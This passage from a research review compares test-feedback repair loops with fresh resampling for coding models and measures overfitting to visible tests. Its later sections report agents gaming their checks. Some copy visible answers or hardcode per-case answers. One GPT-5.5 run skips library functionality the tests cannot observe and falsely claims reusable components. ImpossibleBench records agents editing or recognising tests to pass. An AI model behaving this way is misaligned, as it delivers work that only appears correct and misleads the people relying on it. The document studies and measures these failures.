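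*P2Patch* (2026) describes a system for repairing security flaws that finds a patch to stop a known attack, then searches for another attack that gets past the patch. The search succeeded in 68 of 163 such rounds (42%), so the patches accepted in those rounds were incomplete. The true share of incomplete patches is probably higher, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a patch is sound.

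Harder hidden cases can also produce a gap without any overfitting. To account for this, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, scores a fixed reference design on both sets of cases and subtracts its gap from the agents'. On a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

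## Does test feedback achieve more than a fresh attempt?

For small models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, showing the model its failed program and the test results usually worked no better than asking again for a solution to the original problem. The evidence for larger models is mixed, and almost none of it compares how often the two methods overfit.

### Separating feedback from the extra attempt

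After a failure, a repair loop gives the model feedback and another try, and the extra try helps even without the feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) measured both effects with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small coding model. The model solved 56.6% of tasks on the first attempt, 68.8% after up to eight rounds of repair with test feedback, and 74.9% after up to eight fresh attempts without feedback. The 12.2-point gain from repair therefore can't simply be attributed to the feedback.

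Blind resampling with the same budget is therefore the right control. The budget can be measured in attempts or in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This choice can change the result, because a repair prompt is longer than the original problem, while a small edit is much shorter than a whole program. Some studies also include a placebo, a prompt that resembles feedback but contains no useful information about the fault.

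The choice of scoring tests matters just as much. A repair loop stops when the visible tests pass, so its pass rate on those tests measures how often it met that condition, not how many repairs were correct.

### Two studies of repair rounds

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on HumanEval and a 257-task version of MBPP. When a program failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to four times. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, mostly in the first two repair rounds. But the same tests guided the repairs and scored the final programs, so the results don't show how many of the repaired programs would have failed hidden tests.

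Arimbur also compared repair with resampling for four of the models on HumanEval, again scoring both on the visible tests.

| Model | Repair, up to five attempts | Five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models improve, but the differences are small, and the lead with Llama 3.3 70B is only four problems. Arimbur also acknowledges that the two methods used different settings. The model always gave its most likely output in repair but chose more randomly in resampling.

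Repair used fewer tokens with all four models, but the comparison is unfair to resampling. Repair stopped once a program passed, whereas resampling drew five samples for every problem, including those the model solved on the first attempt. For Llama 3.3 70B, Arimbur's counts imply that repair generated 236 programs and resampling 820. Repair therefore used about 475 tokens per program and resampling about 280, so resampling would probably have used fewer tokens overall if it had also stopped at the first passing program.

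*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann et al., 2026) extended the repair loops of four existing tools and a simple baseline to ten steps, using Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Most of the gain came in the first three or four steps. The study generally scored results with each tool's own checks, such as compiling the code or running its tests. It describes scoring every step on a full held-out suite only for LDB, which here translated programs from one language to another. LDB's completion rate rose by a relative 32% on average at the first step and 1.5% at the second. This is evidence that repair corrected real mistakes, but the study did not compare repair with further attempts made without feedback, which might have done the same.

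Part of a large first-round gain may come from the model learning what the task requires. Kiecker and colleagues ran OpenCodeInterpreter on MBPP with and without the tests in the first prompt. The first repair step raised the completion rate by 5% in relative terms when the prompt included the tests and by 871% when it didn't, because without them the model had solved very few tasks before it saw any test results. The tests probably supplied details missing from the short task descriptions, such as a function's name or the form of its output. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16% on 50 contest problems in a study by Arimbur, who attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format.

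### Failures that the visible tests miss

In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) had three larger models (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 26B) each write one program per task for HumanEval+, MBPP+ and recent LiveCodeBench problems. The 488 programs that failed the full set of tests were the starting point for the study.

Of those 488 programs, 212 (43%) passed every visible test. With no failing test to act on, a repair loop would have stopped and delivered the wrong program, however good the model was at using feedback. A resampling loop that stopped once the visible tests passed would have done the same. In a small experiment in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a Qwen model's first answers passed the visible test on all 15 HumanEval tasks, so every kind of feedback gave the same result.

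Jha wanted to know whether test results could show a model where to edit. The method, called spectrum-based fault localisation, compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. Each line receives a suspicion score:

score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here F is the number of failing tests, f is the number of those that run the line, and p is the number of passing tests that run it. A line that runs in every failing test and no passing test scores 1. If two tests fail and both run a line that two passing tests also run, the line scores 2/√8, or about 0.71. Jha selected the highest-scoring lines, but excluded a program if those lines made up more than 60% of it. This often happens in a function without branches, where every test runs every line and all the scores are equal.

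The visible tests gave a usable location in only 44 of the 488 programs (9.0%). Jha describes this as the share of failures that a loop waiting for a visible failing test could act on, but that figure is too low for ordinary repair. A loop that just returns the error message doesn't need a location, so it could act on the 276 programs that had not passed all the visible tests.

### Rewriting the suspicious lines

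Jha compared three ways of using 16 further attempts at each program:

- In blind resampling, the model wrote a new program from the original problem.
- In localised repair, the model rewrote only the suspicious lines and the rest of the program stayed fixed.
- In the placebo, the model rewrote an equally long stretch of code somewhere else in the program.

Since 44 programs were too few for a firm result, Jha also located faults with a stronger suite, which combined the visible tests with as many as 80 augmented tests per task. A real repair loop would not have the augmented tests. Using them raised the number of usable programs to 177. On these, 10.1% of blind attempts passed every test, compared with 4.4% of localised repairs and 1.1% of placebo edits. Blind resampling solved 40 tasks that localised repair did not, and the reverse was true for 3 tasks.

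When faults were located using only the visible tests, blind attempts succeeded 12.4% of the time and localised repairs 10.7%. This result was inconclusive, as the comparison covered only 44 programs.

Resampling did clearly better than localised repair for both Qwen models, and for Mistral Small 24B, which Jha tested separately on 62 programs (11.9% against 0.6%). For Gemma, localised repair did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

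Localised repair generated an average of 22 tokens per attempt, compared with 371 for a whole program, so sixteen repairs used about as many tokens as one fresh program. Together, the sixteen repairs solved 6.8% of the tasks, while a single blind attempt solved 10.1%. In 49% of localised repairs, the model wrote back exactly the lines it was supposed to replace. When Jha widened the typical edit from one line to five, the copying almost stopped, but localised repair still performed worse than resampling.

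This is a narrow form of repair. The model received the code around the gap but not the failing input or the expected answer, so it could not determine what the program had done wrong. The result is evidence against small edits at the suspicious lines, but weaker evidence about feedback in general.

### Showing small models their failed code

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) showed models the tests they had failed. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. İşcan selected 290 model-task pairs in which all eight earlier programs had failed the visible tests, then gave each pair four new attempts with each of five prompts. One prompt contained only the original problem. The others added the failed program, up to six failed visible tests, both, or the failed program with a placebo list of generic reminders.

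| Added to the original problem | Passed visible tests | Also passed hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 42 | 26 | 38% |
| Failed program and failed tests | 35 | 26 | 26% |
| Failed tests | 23 | 15 | 35% |
| Failed program and generic reminders | 15 | 11 | 27% |
| Failed program | 13 | 8 | 38% |

Showing the model only its failed program cut the number of solved tasks from 26 to 8. Each prompt with a failed program also included a note that the solution had failed and a request for a different one, so İşcan tested adding only that text to the original problem. The models solved 23 tasks, which suggests that the added text did little harm. The failed code, or the longer prompt it created, probably caused the drop.

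Adding the failed tests brought the total back up to 26 solved tasks. Their content seems to have helped, since generic reminders in the same place gave only 11. But feedback solved no more tasks overall than blind resampling. Each method solved 20 tasks that the other did not, so together they solved 46, with twice as many attempts as either used alone.

İşcan's later checks only weakly supported the benefit of the failed tests. On 60 other pairings, the generic reminders did slightly better than the real tests. İşcan also tried 69 pairings where the failed program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, a condition that should favor repair. On these, feedback solved six more tasks than blind resampling, a difference that could be due to chance, and only one more than the placebo.

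Verma's experiment used all 378 MBPP+ tasks and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. The placebo prompt showed the model its program and a notice that the program was incorrect. The feedback prompt added the failing input and the expected and actual values. Another prompt also asked the model to diagnose the fault in writing before changing the code.

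| Model | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Feedback and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

In Verma's study, blind resampling clearly beat the placebo with the two smaller models, and the methods were statistically tied at 7B. Real feedback never differed from the placebo by a statistically significant amount, even though it had an unfair advantage, because the failing inputs came from the same suite that scored the programs. That advantage makes feedback's poor result more convincing, but using the same suite for feedback and scoring also means that the study has no hidden tests and can't measure overfitting.

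Feedback may have compared better with resampling in İşcan's study because of the choice of tasks. İşcan used only tasks on which eight earlier samples had all failed, so resampling was unlikely to do well. Verma, by contrast, retried every task that the model failed once.

### Anchoring on the failed program

Both researchers suggest that a model shown its own failed program tends to stay close to it, which they call anchoring. Verma found that 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see its failed program, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced the copying but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling.

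A longer prompt might also distract a small model. To check this, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the original prompt and found no significant effect on accuracy, which makes prompt length a less likely explanation. İşcan more cautiously presents anchoring as one possible cause, because İşcan's experiment did not separate the effect of the failed code from that of the added length.

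Verma also found that the harm from seeing the failed program shrank as a model's first attempts improved, with a correlation of 0.96 across six runs with Qwen and DeepSeek models. The proposed reason is that a better model's failed program is a better place to start. But part of the trend arises because a model that solves more tasks on the first attempt has fewer left to retry. When the harm is divided by the share of tasks that needed a retry, it is 14% to 18% for the four runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters and declines only in the two largest models, to 11% for DeepSeek 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B.

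### Larger models

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) studied code repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks. Whether a model could fix a failed program depended mainly on the task. It was 36 times as likely to succeed if at least one of its other first samples for the same task had passed. A fresh attempt also has a fair chance on such tasks, so resampling would probably have worked too in many of the cases where repair seemed to help.

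Stronger models get stuck as well. About 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed the same for ten attempts. Showing the model the full history of its attempts raised this share to about 49% and did not improve the recovery rate. On the hardest benchmark, showing the history lowered recovery by 7.5 points.

Other results depend on the model and the difficulty of the task. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on medium coding problems when retrying after each failure as with independent samples. On hard problems, retrying did worse than independent sampling, with or without error messages, though error messages did help smaller Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites a similar finding that several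 rounds of repair could do worse than repeated sampling on contest problems, because the main difficulty was understanding the problem.

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while other models levelled off early. Reasoning models may be better at using feedback, but their improvement also includes the benefit of extra attempts.

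GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, and none of these experiments compares repair with blind resampling for the strongest models of late 2026. Verma's trend suggests that seeing a failed program does less harm to more capable models, but it doesn't show that they gain more from feedback than from a fresh attempt.

### Where targeted repair beat rerunning

The clearest result in favour of repair comes from outside code generation. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several language model agents work together on web tasks, such as finding information or changing something on a site. Restarting 536 failed runs from the beginning, up to three times each, fixed 6.9% of them.

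Their own method looks for a suspicious step, such as an action that breaks one of the task's conditions or repeats earlier work without progress. It replays the recorded run up to that step, gives the agent an instruction suited to the type of mistake, and lets the run continue. A single intervention fixed 20.2% of the failures. Intervening at a random step fixed only 3.7%, so replaying part of the run was not enough alone. General feedback did worse than starting again. Asking the system to reflect on its answer fixed 4.3%, and advice from a separate critic fixed 3.7%.

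The tasks probably explain much of the difference from Jha's result. A fresh run of a long web task has to repeat every step that went right the first time, while a short function contains little worth keeping. Fixing a bug in a large project may be more like the web tasks in this respect, but Luan and colleagues did not test code repair. They also let their system redo everything after the suspicious step, whereas Jha's models could change only a few lines.

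Luan and colleagues set the model to give its most likely output every time, which normally makes repeated attempts more alike and may have made rerunning less effective. The reruns still varied considerably, since 85 of 162 reruns of originally successful runs failed.

A rerun could also succeed by guessing. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The rerun never found the weather records, but the checker accepted its guess of 30%, which was based on general patterns. Such guesses count towards the 6.9%, much as false positives count towards a visible pass rate.

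### Does repair overfit more than resampling?

İşcan's counts come closest to a direct comparison. Under blind resampling, 42 tasks had a program that passed the visible tests, but 16 of them (38%) had none that passed the hidden tests. When the model saw its failed program and the failed tests, the figure was 9 of 35 (26%). This weakly suggests less overfitting with feedback, but a difference of that size could easily be chance, and İşcan did not test its statistical significance. The rate with the placebo was 27%, so the test results may not have contributed to the lower rate.

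These rates also don't exactly match those of a repair loop, because İşcan ran all four attempts and counted a task as solved if any program passed both suites. A loop that stopped at the first program to pass the visible suite would have delivered at least as many wrong programs.

The other experiments can't settle the question. Arimbur and Verma had no hidden tests, Kiecker and colleagues did not try resampling, and Jha reports how many attempts passed every test, which doesn't give an overfitting rate. Ahmed and colleagues measured overfitting after repair for bugs in large projects, but they did not test resampling. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, concludes that the result from Ahmed and colleagues supports concern about the repair loop they tested but does not show that every kind of test-guided repair makes patches worse.

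## What do current agents build when the visible suite decides when they are done?

Current agents nearly always get the visible suite to pass, but can neglect what it doesn't check. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked two coding agents for a reusable software library. All 11 runs that used the visible tests passed at least 221 of the 222. But in 7 of those runs, the library lacked some of the tested behaviour or had code for it that nothing called.

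However, the runs without access to the suite produced less working behaviour, and in another experiment two models completed more requests when they could see tests from earlier work.

### Rebuilding a table component

The agents had to reproduce the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of web page components, in Angular. The original uses React, and both are toolkits for building web pages. Users can sort the table's rows, select them, resize its columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The agents could read the original code, which served as the specification, so there was little doubt about the right behaviour. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out one large demo.

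The 222 tests operate the table in a real browser. One test, for example, clicks a column heading three times and checks that the rows are back in ascending order. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests need a small demo application that puts the table on a page. The agents also had to build this demo to run the tests. They saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code.

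Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

- The agent had no access to the suite.
- The agent could run the suite whenever it liked, and the instructions described it as a development aid and not the goal.
- The agent could run the suite, but the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance. They told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

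### Checking whether the library does the work

A browser test doesn't show whether the library or the demo sorted the rows, so Ma and colleagues examined the code for four parts of the table: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. Each part must track some state, such as which rows the user has selected. They counted a part as missing if the library had no code to track that state, and as unused if the library had the code but the demo never called it.

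They confirmed the results by replacing the relevant library function with one that does nothing, then rerunning the tests for that part. In one Claude run, this cut the number of passing resize tests from 29 to 17, so the demo was using the library. In a GPT-5.5 run with the same original scores, all 29 tests still passed because the demo contained its own resizing code. Disabling the library made no difference for any of the 12 parts that the audit had marked as unused.

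| Model | Access to the suite | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Parts unused or missing in each run, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
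| GPT-5.5 | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Besides the 12 unused parts, 8 were missing. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library. The agent put everything in a single 1,758-line file, but its final message listed reusable table components among the things it had built. In another run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four parts.

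If that part was missing, a developer who wanted to sort a table in another application would have nothing to call. If it was present but unused, the developer could call it, but the 222 passes would be no evidence that it worked. The agents hadn't tested it separately either, since none of the runs with access to the suite included unit tests written by the agent.

### How much the library experiment can show

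The suite helped the agents reproduce the table's behaviour. Without it, they delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with a few unit tests, which didn't cover the clicking and dragging that the browser tests perform. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough.

The agents also worked much longer when they had the suite. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes without it and 65 to 221 minutes with it, running the tests 35 to 114 times. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra work.

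It's less certain how far the suite caused the agents to bypass the library. The table shows no unused parts in the six runs without access, but Ma and colleagues wrote the demos for those runs and made them call the library, so no part could go unused. Parts could still be missing, and one of Claude's three libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, although the audit did not count this against it. The comparison is sounder for selection, sorting and resizing. All six of these libraries had code for all three features, whereas three of the 11 runs that used the suite left out at least one.

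In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent had access to the suite but never ran it. It displayed the command's help text, built a library in about nine minutes and stopped. The library passed 161 tests, similar to the libraries from runs without access. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that running the tests, rather than merely having access to them, leads to the bypassing. However, this is only one run, and they had to supply the demo for it too.

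Claude's demo used the library for all four parts in four of its six runs with access, including all three with the warning. GPT-5.5's demo never did in the five runs where the model used the suite. Claude's results show that an agent can pass all 222 tests with a library that does the demo's work. The experiment can't establish whether the warning made the difference, because Ma and colleagues changed several instructions at once and had only three runs per condition.

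The gap here is between the tests and the request, which was for a library. This differs from test overfitting in the sense used so far, because the agents were scored on tests they could run, and the demos might do just as well on hidden browser tests. A hidden test that loaded the library into a new application would expose the missing parts and show whether the unused parts work. The experiment covered one task and one agent product, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens elsewhere.

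### Users who press for a higher score

Two other experiments scored agents separately on visible and hidden data. Both used examples with known answers instead of unit tests.

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user keeps asking for a better visible score. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs to classify people from census data. They had 600 training examples and 200 visible evaluation examples, with the evaluation answers in the same workspace. After each version, a simulated user reported the score and asked for another improvement.

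All ten runs reached 100% on the visible examples within ten rounds, while accuracy on 200 hidden examples stayed near 81%. Every run used the visible answers as a shortcut. GPT-5.4 first did so after an average of 1.4 rounds and Claude after 3.6. The visible score ended up overstating accuracy on the hidden examples by about 19 points. We can't tell whether the shortcut made the programs worse, because there were no runs without it for comparison.

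The main experiment, AgentPressureBench, used 34 machine-learning tasks involving tables, text and images. Thirteen models attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt, giving 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to identify runs that contained shortcuts. It flagged 403 (30%), although the paper's conclusion gives 462. In a check against human labels, GPT-5.4 missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged 2, so the true number may be higher.

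In about half of the rounds with a shortcut, the program copied the visible answers into its predictions, and in nearly as many it trained on them. Copying can end the work, much as a passing suite ends a repair loop. Many GPT runs reached a perfect visible score early and stopped soon afterwards, having spent little time improving the underlying model.

The gap between visible and hidden scores depended on what the program could do besides reproduce the copied answers. On a task that involved writing out Russian text as it would be spoken, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers and scored 1.00 on the visible examples and 0.97 on the hidden ones. When told not to use the answers, it scored 0.97 on both. On a task that involved locating characters in Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the answers and scored 1.00 on the visible examples but 0.00 on the hidden ones.

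Models that did better on the hidden data generally took more shortcuts, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds (1 would mean identical rankings). The wording of the user's messages mattered too. Chen and colleagues tried several versions, running each with four models on three tasks, or 12 runs per version. By round five, 25% of runs contained a shortcut when the user was mildly encouraging, 75% when the user was insistent, and 42% when the user swore at the agent. Hidden performance was worst when the user swore.

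Explicit instructions had a larger effect. In all 12 runs with the standard instructions, the agent eventually took a shortcut. Telling the agent to treat the visible answers as held-out test data reduced this to 9 runs, and forbidding it to use them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1. The answers were still in the workspace, so the agent could have ignored the instruction and taken the shortcut.

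### Tuning a program on real recordings

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), no user pressed for improvement. The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an automatic transcript of a recording, a program had to identify which verses the person had recited and which words belonged to each. It also had to reject recordings that weren't recitations.

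Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) each made three attempts. The agents changed the program, measured its error on the visible recordings, and kept the change only if the error fell. They could try up to 30 changes in an hour. The error was 2.0 for a program that rejected every recording and close to zero for a perfect one.

In the first experiment, all 258 recordings were visible, and the report on each failure included the correct verses. Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. A few verse numbers could have a legitimate use, but many of these were answers to individual recordings. One program, for example, checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned its answer. Repair loops often reveal correct answers in the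 same way, by reporting the expected result of a failed test.

In the second experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 107 recordings hidden and removed the correct answers from the failure reports. They also told the agents about the hidden recordings and prevented them from reading files from other runs. The new programs contained no memorised verse numbers. Because all four changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

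| Run | Changes tried | Error on visible recordings | Error on hidden recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

Codex's average gap between visible and hidden error was 0.231, more than four times Claude's 0.052. Nearly all of that difference came from one mistake by the second Codex program, which accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The hidden set had only two such recordings, so accepting one added 0.5 to the error. Without that mistake, the program's hidden error would have been 0.088, and Codex's average gap would have been about 0.064, close to Claude's.

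Codex's programs were also slightly better at the main task. Excluding the rejection mistake, their average hidden error was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. Codex's first program went through more than twice as many changes as its second and had a much lower visible error, but the two did almost equally well on the hidden verses. The extra tuning widened the gap between visible and hidden error without noticeably changing the program's performance on new recordings.

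A program tuned this way can still be useful. The best one replaced a hand-built program in the app. Its hidden error was 0.079, compared with 0.76 for the old program, or about 0.26 excluding the old program's rejection mistake. Askarbekuly and colleagues used the hidden results to choose the winner, so 0.079 may slightly understate its true error.

### When seeing tests helps

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) compared agents' work on the same tasks with and without visible tests. They took sequences of changes from the histories of 140 Python projects and turned each change into a written request. An agent attempted the next request in a sequence, starting from code that had passed all the tests for the earlier requests.

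The experiment compared agents that could read and run the developers' tests for earlier requests with agents working without them. The tests for the new behaviour stayed hidden from both. Access to the earlier tests raised the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, whether people or the agent itself had written the existing code. The two models already completed about 93% to 95% of these requests without the tests, so the gain probably removed more than half of their failures. Cuadron and Gupta also ran two other models, but technical differences between the runs made those results unusable for this comparison.

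They give two reasons for the improvement. The first is protection against regressions, since an agent that breaks an older feature can see the failing test and correct the mistake before it finishes. To succeed, an agent had to keep the older behaviour working as well as add the new behaviour, so some of the tests used for scoring were visible in this version.

The second reason is that the earlier tests reveal names and conventions that the hidden tests depend on. Suppose a request says that a program should report an error when a settings file is missing. The hidden test checks for the project's own `ConfigError`, which the request doesn't mention. An agent that has seen `ConfigError` in the earlier tests will probably use it. Without those tests, it might reasonably choose Python's standard `FileNotFoundError` and fail. In this way, a visible test can raise the hidden pass rate by supplying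 information missing from the request, without improving the program's logic.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. Learning a project's conventions helps a developer who wants new code to fit in. However, the leak makes overfitting harder to measure, because some failures without visible tests may be due to an incomplete request.

### Why a cheating rate is not an overfitting rate

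Agents sometimes pass tests by deliberately recognising the test inputs or changing the tests, which is different from writing a fix that is too narrow. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing existing tests to contradict the written request, for example by requiring a function that detects prime numbers to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the request, which no passing program could do, so they counted any pass as cheating.

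Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of a similar set based on LiveCodeBench. On another LiveCodeBench set, its cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when it was instructed to stop and report faulty tests. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and prevented agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised them.

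The newest models still differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measured cheating across 25 scenarios for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, published in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that the link between ability and shortcuts seen in AgentPressureBench may not hold for newer models.

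These rates also depend on the scenarios. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. That was the lowest of any model there, but more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

A cheating rate can be far above or below an overfitting rate. GPT-5's 76% cheating rate comes from tasks that offered no honest way to pass, whereas most ordinary tasks do offer one. An agent can also overfit without cheating. Suppose it attempts 100 ordinary tasks honestly, 80 of its programs pass the visible tests, and 20 of those 80 fail hidden tests because they are too narrow. Its cheating rate is 0%, but its overfitting rate is 25%. Most of the gap on SpecBench came from this kind of overfitting without cheating.

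## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Improving the visible tests is the best-supported remedy. In a study of programs that broke after a software upgrade, adding one well-chosen input cut the share of wrong repairs that passed the tests from 41% to 6.5%, without rejecting additional correct repairs. Tests that models wrote for themselves helped less, and made code worse when the expected answers were wrong. Asking a model to keep looking for bugs without tests broke many working programs. Holding some tests back shows how large the gap is, but their results become less trustworthy each time they guide another repair.

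### One input from the release note

Chen, Zhu and colleagues built their repair tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (a system for running JavaScript outside a browser) and the SQLite database. Many of these changes raise no error. For instance, Python 3.12 adds decimal fractions more accurately than Python 3.9 did, so a program's totals may no longer match those already stored in a ledger. The repaired program should reproduce the old totals.

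An everyday input often can't show whether a program still gives the same output on a new version of the software. Adding 1, 2 and 3 gives 6 in both versions, but adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in the old version and 1.0 in the new one. The researchers used the release note for each change to write one "edge input" that the change affects. They got the expected output by running the old program on the old version, so nobody had to work out the right answer.

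The researchers first ran the tests on every repair that could be built from a fixed set of code fragments, across 52 tasks. With typical inputs alone, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed, and adding the edge input reduced this to 6.5%. Both sets of tests rejected 1.0% of the correct repairs. On 15 changes that the researchers added after first noticing the effect, the share of wrong repairs that passed fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

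Four models then chose repairs from the same fragments, with one chance to revise a repair that failed a visible check. The overfitting rates below come from the study's counts. For the middle column, the model also wrote its own inputs, and the old program again supplied the answers.

| Model | Typical inputs | Plus the model's own inputs | Plus the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 23% | 8% |
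| gpt-oss-20b | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 5% | 2% | 2% |

No model produced fewer correct repairs with the edge input, and gpt-oss-20b produced 353 instead of 320 in 456 attempts.

The edge input helped less when a stronger model wrote whole programs. It cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b and from 65% to 11% for qwen3.6, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model. GPT-5.6-luna wrote just 23 wrong programs that ran cleanly on the typical input, so its figures are rough, but they fit Iyengar's finding that tests catch a smaller share of a strong model's mistakes. Every correct program that ran cleanly still passed.

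### What the extra input costs and what it misses

Someone has to read the release note and write the input, which takes little work. A bigger restriction is that the old program must give the right answer. It usually does after an upgrade, but often doesn't when the program has an ordinary bug, as with the tests generated from buggy Java programs.

One input also checks only one point in the range of behaviour that changed. To see what it could miss, Chen, Zhu and colleagues collected 297 wrong programs that were especially hard to catch, nearly all of which passed on typical inputs. Of these, 31 passed on the edge input. Some had a limit or constant that was slightly off, and others applied a special case too broadly. On three inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna, 24 of the 297 passed, but only 10 passed on both the edge input and these three. Values just above and below a documented limit would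 probably catch more of the remaining programs than more inputs of the same kind.

The researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden tests from the same release notes, so the two may resemble each other more than they would in practice. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs are a useful check, because the model was given the release note and the requirement but not the program or the hidden tests. With up to three of its inputs per task, the tests accepted 7.0% of wrong repairs. Excluding three inputs that happened to match hidden ones raised this to 9.0%. Generating the inputs took one model call per task.

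A model can choose inputs well but judge poorly which ones to keep. The researchers worried that some old outputs would no longer be valid after the upgrade, for instance if they depended on a module that no repair could restore. They had GPT-5.6-luna mark whether each input was still binding, and kept only those that were. With the filtered tests, the rate of wrong repairs accepted was 15.7%, above the 10% ceiling the researchers had set before the trial.

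The model had marked 35 of its 176 inputs as no longer binding, and these were disproportionately the ones that exposed the change. The filter also could not have helped here, because the unfiltered inputs rejected no extra correct repairs. On two larger sets of possible repairs, the unfiltered inputs rejected about 4% of correct repairs, compared with 1% for typical inputs alone, but the filter prevented none of those rejections.

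Smaller models wrote less useful inputs. On the hardest set, 9.4% of wrong repairs were accepted and 8.3% of correct ones were rejected with inputs from qwen3.6. With inputs from Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of wrong repairs were accepted.

### When the model writes the expected answers

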